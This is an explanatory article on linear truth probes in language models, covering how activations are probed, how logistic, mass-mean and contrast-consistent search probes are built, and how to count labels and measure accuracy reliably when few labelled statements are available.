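# How many labelled examples a linear truth probe needs in a language model

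## Truth directions, probes and labels

A linear truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model as it processes a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answer can be wrong even when its internal state contains the right one. Training on human text teaches a model human errors, and training on human ratings can reward errors that the raters miss. Training a probe normally requires a set of statements that people have already labelled true or false, but the size of that set varies widely. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used 1,116 labelled statements about cities, while *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that trains without labels. Understanding how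 both can be sensible requires knowing what a probe consists of and which parts of it the labels determine.

### From a sentence to an activation

A language model given the true statement "The city of Paris is in France." or the false statement "The city of Paris is in Australia." first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from earlier tokens.

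Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. If each word is one token and the full stop is another, the Paris sentence has eight tokens, so the layers produce 8 × 32 = 256 vectors for it. Each of these vectors is an activation. Below, h is an activation and d is its length, here 4,096.

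A probe uses one activation per statement, so its designer has to choose a token and a layer. The token is easier to choose. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the true and false sentences have identical activations at "Paris" and first differ at the country's name. The final token's activation can carry information from the whole sentence, and most work on truth probes uses it.

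Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an intervention to check which token's activations to probe. They gave a model a prompt that ended in a false statement about Chicago, replaced individual activations with those from a matching true statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was at the statement's last word and closing punctuation. They chose the punctuation because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

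The best layer for a probe depends on the kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues got near-perfect probes for simple city statements from layer 4 onwards, but arithmetic needed much later layers. A common way to choose a layer, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, is to pick the one where true and false activations lie farthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12. Computing this ratio requires knowing which statements are true, so this method uses labels before training starts.

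### What a truth direction is

A model represents a property linearly at a given layer if one direction in the d-dimensional activation space separates cases with the property from cases without it. A direction is a vector w of d numbers. Multiplying w and an activation h entry by entry and summing the products gives a score, w·h, which measures how far h lies along w. If true statements score high and false ones score low, w is a truth direction.

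One pair of sentences is not enough to find the truth direction. Subtracting the activation of the Australia sentence from that of the France sentence gives the difference between true and false, but also everything else that distinguishes France from Australia. The differences between countries tend to cancel only over many statements.

The claim that truth is linearly represented therefore applies to a particular setting. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose a definition that fixes the model, the place in the model, the property, the dataset and a tolerated error ε. The property counts as linearly represented if some linear function of the activation has an average error of at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and errors counted as wrong verdicts, some linear probe must reach at least 95% accuracy on that dataset. The same model can meet this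 definition for city statements and fail it for sums. Meeting the definition shows that a good direction exists, but not how many labels it takes to find one.

Many properties are not linear. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that every property is linear "almost certainly false", but includes truthfulness among the properties for which single directions repeatedly work.

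Truth probes use information that is already in the model's trained activations, rather than creating a direction from the labels. Bao and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about animals. The linear probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. With the trained weights, every probe reached 1.0. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that on most truth datasets, a classifier that sees only short word sequences predicts truth at close to chance, so the wording gives little indication of which statements are true. Lee and colleagues stress that probing alone cannot show whether the model uses the information when producing text.

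### The three jobs of a label

To turn the score into a verdict, a linear probe adds an offset b and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b)

The verdict is "true" when p(h) exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when w·h exceeds the threshold −b. The sigmoid rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 without changing any verdict.

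A label is one human verdict, true or false, on one statement. It can help to fix a probe's direction, orientation or threshold, and a probe can have one of these right and another wrong. Suppose some w gives the France sentence a score of 1.4 and the Australia sentence 0.6, and other true and false statements have similar scores. This direction separates true statements from false ones. With a threshold of 1, the probe classifies every statement correctly, but with a threshold of 0 it classifies every statement as true and gets only half of a balanced dataset right. The orientation is the choice of which end of the line through activation space means "true". Reversing the sign of w keeps the same line but changes the scores to −1.4 and −0.6, so with a threshold of −1 every verdict is wrong.

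The direction, threshold and orientation contain very different amounts of information. The length of w does not affect how statements rank, so a direction in 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 free numbers. The threshold is one number and the orientation is one bit. Finding the direction may need far fewer than 4,095 labels, because activations usually vary substantially in far fewer than 4,096 directions. But "ten labels were enough" is a much weaker claim if those labels only set the orientation of a direction found by other means.

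A threshold can depend on labels even when it isn't fitted to them. Marks and Tegmark, like Poulis and colleagues, subtract the average activation from all the data and set b to zero. If half the statements are true, zero then falls midway between the average true score and the average false score. But building a dataset that is half true requires knowing which statements are true. If 90% of the statements were true, zero would lie nine tenths of the way from the average false score to the average true score, and the probe could reject many true statements.

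AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also means that a probe with a badly chosen threshold can still have a high AUROC. It does depend on the orientation of w, so reversing w turns an AUROC of 1 into 0. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, which means the probes separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but with the wrong sign. A plausible explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and the country go together, which matches truth in plain statements and opposes it in negated ones.

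### Three ways to get a probe

A logistic probe learns all three parts from the labels at once. An optimiser adjusts w and b until the probabilities p(h) fit the labels as closely as possible. This is the standard method. However, when there are fewer labels than dimensions, many different directions can fit the labels perfectly.

The direction of a mass-mean probe is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones, so finding it requires no optimiser. The labels determine both the direction and which end of it represents true, while the threshold comes from centring the data or from a further step. Marks and Tegmark introduced the probe under this name, with an optional correction for the spread of the activations.

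Contrast-consistent search (CCS), developed by Burns and colleagues, looks for a truth direction without using labels. It uses contrast pairs, which are two versions of a statement or answer, exactly one of which is true, such as "Is the city of Paris in France? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Writing a pair doesn't require knowing which version is true. The method searches for a probe that assigns a high probability to one version in each pair and a low probability to the other.

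### Why CCS leaves the orientation open

Before the search, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within every pair would be the last word. Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. The loss for one pair, which the optimiser minimises on average over all pairs, is

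L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min{p⁺, p⁻}²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything. The second part, the confidence term, penalises that because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The total loss is 0.0025 for outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5.

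Swapping "true" and "false" everywhere turns every p into 1 − p. For a linear probe, this only requires changing the signs of w and b, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Inside the consistency term, p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) becomes (1 − p⁺) − p⁻, which is the same number with the opposite sign, so its square is unchanged. The confidence term becomes min{1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻}². If the two probabilities add up to 1, this is also unchanged, because 1 − p⁺ is p⁻ and 1 − p⁻ is p⁺. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95 then has the same loss as its swapped version, which gives it 0.05.

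This symmetry is exact only for pairs that satisfy the consistency condition. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while the swapped outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.02. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, trace the difference to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. The term favours low probabilities whichever answers are correct, so it does not help find the orientation. The paper repairs the term by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The symmetry is then exact, and both sets of outputs give 0.02.

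The missing bit therefore has to come from another source. Burns and colleagues measured test accuracy under both orientations and reported the higher one, which uses the test labels. They also sketched a way to avoid labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false. The side where the probe puts this joined statement is therefore the false side. This method requires a model that handles "and" correctly.

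The loss leaves open which property the probe tracks, as well as the orientation of its direction. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a classifier can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 when the question mentions France, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, although the values don't depend on which answer is true. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find it. But it does mean that a low loss doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks truth, and that labels may be needed to choose between directions as well as to orient one.

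### What labels cost, and what they record

Labelling statements about cities takes almost no work. Marks and Tegmark generated their labels from a public list of the world's cities. Their Spanish translation dataset took more work because one of them, a Spanish speaker, had to go through it by hand and delete words with several acceptable translations. For another test set, they took general claims that human labellers had judged and kept only those on which the labellers agreed. But one of the statements labelled "true" is "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", and a botanist and a cook might disagree about that.

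The harder case is a question that nobody can reliably judge, and Burns and colleagues designed CCS with that case in mind. No budget can buy reliable labels for such questions, so any labels for a probe must come from questions that people can answer, and the direction it learns must generalize to the ones they can't.

Labels also record something slightly different from what many users of probes want to measure. A statement's truth, what people believe about it, and what the model believes can all differ. The model's belief here means whatever information inside the model makes its predictions succeed. All three agree on "Paris is in France", so a label cannot tell them apart, and Marks and Tegmark say that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". But if a model has absorbed a widespread error about where some small town lies, a careful labeller marks the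 erroneous statement false, while a probe that faithfully follows the model's belief outputs "true". The test counts this as the probe's mistake. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is currently no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

The instruction given to the model can also interfere with a probe. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe from class averages while asking models whether a proposed answer was correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.815, but the same probe fell to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, although the answers had not changed. Removing the directions that vary with the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.802.

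### The question, stated precisely

Fix a model, a layer, a token position and a method for building the probe. Choose a target accuracy a, a dataset D from which the test statements come, and a tolerated failure rate δ. The number of labels the probe needs is then

n* = the smallest n for which Pr[accuracy on D ≥ a] ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability runs over the random choice of which n statements receive labels, and over any randomness in training. An example would be 95% accuracy on unseen city statements in at least 19 out of 20 draws. The reliability has to be part of the question because an average can conceal total failures: a method that scores 100% in nine draws and gets the orientation backwards in the tenth, scoring 0%, has an average accuracy of 90%. And n has to include every label that went into the probe, including any that chose the layer, set the threshold or decided which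 end of the direction means "true".

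## Counting labels and measuring accuracy against them

A label curve plots a probe's accuracy on held-out statements against the number of labels used to build it. The number n* is the label count at which the curve reaches the target accuracy often enough. Undercounting the labels shifts the curve left and makes a method appear to need fewer labels than it does. A small test set or too few repetitions can move the curve up or down by chance.

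### Labels that escape the count

The simplest case is orientation, meaning which end of the probe's direction counts as true. Burns and colleagues took the better orientation on each test set, which used up to 400 labels to supply one bit. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) chooses the orientation with the higher AUROC. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a separate labelled validation set and flips any probe whose AUROC there is below 0.5. For a good direction, the method hardly matters, because a few labels would usually give the same orientation. But taking the better orientation on the test set also raises the score of a useless probe. If the probe's outputs are coin flips, the better orientation averages 52% accuracy on 400 statements and 59% on 20.

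The choice of layer can use labels even when the probe is unsupervised. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS worked best on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Sometimes the labels come from an earlier study. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained spam detectors on layer 20 of the model Gemma-2-9B. They chose that layer because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had found it best. The earlier comparison used 113 classification datasets with up to 1,024 training labels each. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, offer even more options than layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes an earlier method that fits a logistic probe to every head and keeps the heads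 with the highest validation accuracy.

Choosing a prompt raises the same problem. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes does well with a single unlabelled contrast pair, but for that experiment they used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy. Measuring zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers correctly without seeing worked examples, requires labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much such a choice affects scores when a model sees five labelled examples in its prompt. Prompts chosen using only those five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower than the prompts that did best on held-out data.

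For logistic probes, designers also tune the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed it in advance for their main results. In an appendix they tuned it on a separate pool of labelled examples, and they state that the label counts on the horizontal axis of those plots exclude this pool.

A label count can leave out labels in two ways. It may omit examples that were labelled but discarded to balance the classes. If 10% of statements are false, an annotator who wants one true and one false example must label about ten statements on average, although the probe trains on two. A count may also cover only one class. The "handful of positive examples" in Tyagi and Heimersheim's title comes with 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty. Counting only positives is fair if the negatives need no labelling, for instance because a model's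 ordinary behaviour is reliably honest. With factual statements, someone usually has to check both classes.

Image classification had this problem earlier. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) reports that researchers usually tuned methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones on validation sets much larger than the labelled training set. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) cites a validation set over 50 times larger than the training set. It also found that tuning works with a validation set of realistic size, so researchers can still tune if they include the validation labels in the count.

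Suppose a designer uses the same 10 labels to train a probe on each of a model's 32 layers, then keeps the probe with the best accuracy on 100 other labelled statements. This probe has used 110 labels. By the standard that Perez and colleagues propose for few-shot learning, it should be compared with a probe that may train on all 110. If the designer also uses the 100 statements to set the probe's orientation, the total is still 110, because those labels are already counted. If the layer was already known from an earlier project on the same model, the probe needs only 10 additional labels, but anyone who starts with a new model needs all 110.

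The 100 statements can't also serve as a test set. If all 32 layers had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 88% on those statements by luck. Real layers make similar errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

### Drawing the curve

A trustworthy curve takes six steps:

1. Set aside a test set first and use it for every point on the curve. Split by fact, so that if "Paris is in France" is in the training pool, "Paris is in Australia" is not in the test set.
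2. Shuffle the remaining statements and take the first 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each subset then contains the previous one, as it would for someone who keeps labelling, and this makes differences between sizes less noisy.
3. Fix the layer, token, normalisation and regularisation in advance. Otherwise, choose them using only the labels in the subset, or add the extra labels to the count.
4. Fit every method to the same subset, and record its accuracy and AUROC on the test set.
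5. Reshuffle and repeat at least 30 times.
6. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the worst draw at each size.

A very small random subset may contain only one class, and then neither a logistic nor a mass-mean probe can learn a direction. With a balanced pool, this happens in half of all draws of two statements and in one in eight draws of four. Single-class draws should count as failures, unless the experimenter forces each subset to contain both classes and includes any labels this discards in the label count.

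Choosing settings within the subset requires no extra labels, but it works poorly when the subset is tiny. Kantamneni and colleagues tested 20 subset sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and chose settings differently depending on the size. For 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time, trained on the rest and averaged the results. From 13 to 128 they held out a sixth at a time, and above that they used a single 80/20 split. With 2 or 3 examples, they could only choose the setting with the best AUROC on the training examples. In thousands of dimensions almost any setting separates three points perfectly, so that choice is close to arbitrary. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts by holding out examples in this way, they recovered only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Although they tested prompts rather than probes, a fixed default is probably safer below a dozen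 labels.

A curve based on too few draws can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1 draw in 20 has a 60% chance of going unseen in 10 draws, the number Tyagi and Heimersheim used for their main models, and a 21% chance in 30. Thirty draws are enough for a decent estimate of the mean, but showing with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1 draw in 20 takes 59 draws without a failure. Extra draws need no extra labels, since they reuse the same pool. But as the subset size approaches the pool size, the draws overlap more, and their spread understates how much a fresh set of labels would change the result.

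### The error in a single accuracy figure

A probe's test accuracy is also an estimate. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has m independent statements, the standard error is

s = √(p(1 − p)/m)

For an accuracy of 80% on 400 statements, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%.

| Test statements | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Standard error at 95% accuracy |
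| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

Repeated draws don't reduce this error, because every draw uses the same test statements. If the 400 statements are 200 contrast pairs, and the probe always gets both halves right or both wrong, there are only 200 independent results and the standard error is 2.8 points. Based on the standard error at 80% accuracy, it takes about 6,100 independent test examples to be 95% confident that a measured error rate is within 1 point of the truth. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* gives a figure of nearly 20,000 because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any accuracy.

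Comparing two probes takes fewer statements if both are tested on the same ones. McNemar's test uses only the statements that exactly one probe gets right. If a is the number that only the first probe gets right and b the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose one probe scores 84% and another 80% on 400 statements, a difference of 16 statements. If they disagree on 20 statements, split 18 to 2, the statistic is 12.8 and the difference is significant. If they disagree on 100, split 58 to 42, the statistic is 2.56 and the difference could be due to chance.

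Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used this test to check a method for planning the size of a probing dataset. Their method starts with a pilot study that measures the accuracy gap between two probes. A theoretical bound then gives the number of training examples needed to keep each probe within ε, half of that gap, of the best achievable accuracy:

n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ)/ε²

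Here |F| is the number of different probes that the computer can represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The formula's estimates were far too high. About 1,000 examples were enough to distinguish the language model BERT from a copy damaged by training on scrambled sentences, but the formula gave between 17,000 and 50,000. For BERT against an older set of word vectors, about 16,000 were enough, but the formula gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million.

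The paper also miscalculates |F|. Each weight can take 2³² values, so |F| is 2³² raised to the number of weights, but the paper multiplies 2³² by the number of weights instead. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, the paper's value of |F| gives 40,000 examples and the correct value gives about 73 million, so this bound can't be used to set a label budget.

Zhu and colleagues afterwards ran a check worth copying. They repeatedly resampled the test items and counted how often McNemar's test detected the gap between two probes, aiming for at least 80% of the time. Their tasks were grammatical, such as detecting a sentence's tense. The check finds how much data is needed to tell two probes apart, which may be more or less than a probe needs to reach a given accuracy.

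### Why accuracy and AUROC separate when labels are few

A few labels can determine a probe's direction much more precisely than its threshold, and a bad threshold lowers accuracy but not AUROC. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The AUROC is 0.92. Accuracy is 84% with the threshold at 0 but falls to 74% with the threshold at 1.

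If the direction is already known, a natural threshold is the midpoint between the average scores of the labelled true and labelled false statements. With n labels, half of each class, the standard error of this midpoint in the example is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two labels, 0.25 for 16 and 0.1 for 100. With two labels, the threshold is off by more than 1 about 16% of the time.

Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because, in their set-up, a logistic probe's scores are centred at zero and a mass-mean probe's raw scores are not. A shared threshold of zero would therefore penalise the mass-mean probe for something unrelated to its direction. But anyone who needs verdicts has to set a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how many labels that takes. Plotting both AUROC and accuracy against the number of labels helps show whether the threshold is the problem. If AUROC is already high and accuracy is still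 low, more labels should go towards setting the threshold, or it should be set from unlabelled data if the share of true statements is known.

### Baselines

An accuracy of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing what accuracy is possible with no labels, or with many more. One baseline is a probe whose direction is drawn at random. It should use the same layer, normalisation and rule for choosing the orientation as the real probe. Random probes can score well above 50%, so 50% is too low a baseline.

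Zero-shot prompting needs no labels. Burns and colleagues found that it averaged 62.8% across five models, and 67.2% after they shifted the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. CCS averaged 71.2%. The shift relies on knowing that the test set is balanced, so a method described as label-free can still use information about the labels. Marks and Tegmark made the same adjustment to a prompt with worked examples, and also varied the number of examples and resampled the prompts to maximise performance. For a probe trained on n labelled statements, the most relevant comparison is often a prompt that contains the same statements and labels. Canavan and colleagues include prompts with correct labels as a ceiling and prompts with random labels as a baseline, which separates the effect of the labels from the effect of showing the format.

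A shuffled-label test measures how well a procedure does when the labels contain no information. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applies this test to a probe that predicts a behaviour rather than truth, namely whether Llama-3.3-70B will answer a request with a clarifying question. The data are 100 activations of 8,192 numbers each. With far fewer labels than dimensions, a probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are random, so Jalal-Kamali measured accuracy only on held-out examples. Jalal-Kamali then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of regularisation, 200 times per layer. The best layer reached 0.866 (chance is 0.5) and beat all 200 shuffled runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. If a designer reports only the best layer, each shuffled run should also search all the layers and keep its best result.

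Passing this test doesn't show what the probe has detected. The same probe on a much smaller model, which had not produced any of the responses, reached 0.72, probably because some requests are more ambiguous. The test is also weak for very small subsets. Two true and two false labels have only six arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. With four of each, there are 70 arrangements, and the minimum is 1/70.

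The supervised ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained on all the labels available. For Burns and colleagues it averaged 83.7%, using a training split of 600 questions for most datasets. More labels might raise it further. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage and deception, tests for this by resampling the test episodes 1,000 times and computing, each time, the gain in AUROC when the training set grows from 39,000 rows to 152,980. If the interval for the gain lies above zero, the curve of AUROC against training rows has not levelled off.

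### A definition of "enough"

*How well do truth probes generalise?* scores each probe by its accuracy on a dataset as a share of the accuracy reached by training directly on that dataset, and its best probe scores 92%. Measuring against this ceiling is sensible, because if the ceiling is 80%, no number of labels will get a linear probe to 95%. But a simple ratio makes bad probes look better than they are. If the ceiling is 95%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, scores 53%.

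A more useful definition is that n labels, counting every label used, are enough if the probe's accuracy is within 5 points of the supervised ceiling and above zero-shot accuracy in at least 95% of draws. This definition is n* from before, with δ = 0.05 and the target accuracy a set by the ceiling and the zero-shot baseline. Suppose the ceiling is 92% and zero-shot accuracy is 80%, so the target is 87%. If 9 of 60 draws fall below 87% with 16 labels and none do with 32, then 32 labels are enough but 16 are not, even if the mean with 16 is 90%. The 5-point tolerance is a convention, but a much smaller one would be hard to measure on a few hundred test statements.

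The zero-shot condition matters because sometimes no number of labels is enough for a probe to beat zero-shot prompting. Burns and colleagues tested T0, a model that had trained on nine of their ten datasets. They report 90.5% accuracy for both adjusted zero-shot prompting and the supervised ceiling, so labelling examples would not improve accuracy in that case.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to plot accuracy against the number of labels for logistic probes, mass-mean probes and CCS with a few orientation labels on the same statements. Marks and Tegmark come closest. They trained all three kinds of probe on the same datasets, but only at one training size, 80% of each. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also compares the three. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares logistic and mass-mean probes, again on a single 80/20 split.

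Each existing curve leaves something out. Kantamneni and colleagues included several datasets of true and false answers, but no mass-mean or CCS probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested logistic probes and a probe related to the mass-mean probe, but only on spam and dishonesty. Burns and colleagues drew a curve for CCS with 32 draws per size, but its horizontal axis is the number of unlabelled pairs.

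These studies can show which method does better with a given number of labels on a given dataset and how quickly one method improves, but not how many labels one method needs to overtake another, because that requires testing both on the same model, layer and test set. Supervised probes average 83.7% in Burns and colleagues' experiments and about 70% in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), while Poulis and colleagues got near-perfect results on simple city statements. Subtracting one study's CCS accuracy from another's logistic accuracy would therefore mostly measure the difference between datasets. Anyone with several hundred labelled statements could run the missing experiment with little compute, because the model computes the activations only once and fitting a linear probe to them usually takes seconds.

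## Training a logistic probe on few labels

Many directions fit a few dozen labels equally well, so the labels alone don't determine which one a logistic probe learns. Regularisation, the penalty on the size of the weights, is the main way to control this.

### The loss and its penalty

Let y be +1 for a statement labelled true and −1 for one labelled false. The optimiser minimises

J(w, b) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ln(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

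where the sum runs over the n labelled statements and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Each term in the sum is small when the score is far on the correct side of the threshold. The France sentence scored 1.4 against a threshold of 1, so its term is ln(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.51. The first part, ½‖w‖², is the L2 penalty. A smaller C gives the labels less influence and so makes the penalty stronger. The software library scikit-learn uses C = 1 by default.

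Setting the derivative of J to zero shows what the fitted direction consists of:

w = C Σ y q h

Here q is the probability that the fitted probe assigns to the wrong class for that statement. The direction is therefore a weighted sum of true activations minus a weighted sum of false ones, and statements near the threshold or on the wrong side of it get the most weight. With a very strong penalty, every q is near 0.5, so if the classes are balanced, the direction approaches the mass-mean probe's direction.

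With one true and one false label, w always points along the difference between the two activations, so tuning C can't improve its direction. With 100 labels, w is a combination of the 100 activations, so it can't include any part of the truth direction outside their span.

### Why perfect training accuracy is uninformative

If the n labelled activations are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, the equations w·h = y have a solution for every possible set of labels. One solution is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the activations. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this solution to show that such data are separable. A hundred statements have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 10³⁰. If their activations are linearly independent in 4,096 dimensions, each labelling has a linear probe that fits it perfectly, so even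 random labels would give 100% training accuracy.

Probes with the same training accuracy can also rely on different information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) fitted a logistic truth probe at four penalty strengths, from C = 0.01 to no penalty. Training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the features with the largest weights changed with the penalty. The paper therefore left the logistic probe out of its main experiments.

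Cross-validation doesn't fully solve the problem when there are very few labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most methods reached a perfect validation AUROC on their smallest training sets, so they used a tie-breaking rule to choose among them.

### What happens without a penalty

If a probe separates the training statements, multiplying w and b by the same number above 1 lowers the loss without changing how any statement is classified. The France sentence is 0.4 above the threshold, which gives it a probability of 0.60. Multiplying w and b by 10 raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the sentence's loss from 0.51 to 0.02. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so no finite w minimises it.

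However, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that under gradient descent the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary with the greatest distance to the nearest training activation. In the formula for w, the weights q concentrate on the few statements closest to the boundary.

This makes an unpenalised probe sensitive to single labels. A mislabelled statement usually lies deep among statements of the other class, but when n is below d the probe can still fit the wrong label. The statement then tends to be among the closest to the boundary and can change the probe's direction substantially.

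The direction also converges very slowly. Its remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. In practice the direction depends on when the optimiser stops, so two people who train an "unpenalised" probe on the same labels can get different probes.

### How strong the penalty should be

Logistic probes on activations tend to work better with penalties much stronger than the default. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tillman and Mossing found that C = 0.001 worked best for probes on GPT-4o's activations. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), high-dimensional probes improved steadily as the penalty strengthened from C = 4 to C = 0.05, while the AUROC of a baseline that didn't read activations changed by less than 0.01.

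How much tuning the penalty helps depends on the dataset. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a tuned penalty with a fixed one equivalent to C = 1 on six models and six datasets. At the best layer, tuning added 3.1 percentage points of accuracy on average. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it made almost no difference on city statements (99.5% tuned, 99.8% fixed) but raised accuracy from 67.4% to 73.5% on Common, a harder dataset. The final probes were trained on about 80% of each dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how much tuning helps with ten or twenty labels.

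Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six values of C with 900 labels. C = 0.0001 was within 0.001 of the best AUROC for all six of their models. The default C = 1 lowered AUROC by 0.010 to 0.031, and C = 0.00001, the strongest penalty, lowered it by 0.002 to 0.023. At that label count, a poor choice of penalty therefore reduced AUROC only modestly, and the penalty could be wrong by a factor of ten without much harm.

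### Scaling, centring and reducing the dimension

The effect of a given C depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, w can halve and give the same scores, so C has to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the same balance between the loss and the penalty. Before fitting, Gao and colleagues standardise each of the d numbers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training statements. Otherwise a few numbers with very large variance could dominate the choice of penalty. *Telling FIBS* instead keeps the numbers' relative sizes by dividing all those at a layer by one constant, their root-mean-square norm over 512 training rows.

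Standardising the activations adds noise when there are few labelled statements, because a standard deviation estimated from eight statements is typically off by about a quarter. Estimating it doesn't require labels, though, so one can use unlabelled statements of the same kind.

C = 1 is also a weak penalty when activations are standardised. Two random standardised vectors in 4,096 dimensions are about 90 apart. If a probe is trained on only one true and one false statement separated by that distance, it gives each training label a probability of 0.998 with C = 1 and 0.84 with C = 0.0024.

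Centring matters mainly for probes without an offset, such as the one Poulis and colleagues trained, because it sets their threshold. If eight labelled statements come at random from a balanced pool, 29% of draws contain at least six of one class, and the average of such a draw is a poor midpoint between the classes. Fitting an unpenalised offset b avoids this dependence on centring, and weighting the two classes equally stops the larger one from dominating the loss.

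Another option is to reduce the dimension first. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects false content in model responses, standardises the activations and projects them onto their k leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The probe then has k + 1 parameters instead of d + 1. This makes training accuracy informative again, because a linear probe with 10 components and an offset has only about a 3 in 10¹⁷ chance of being able to separate 100 randomly labelled points.

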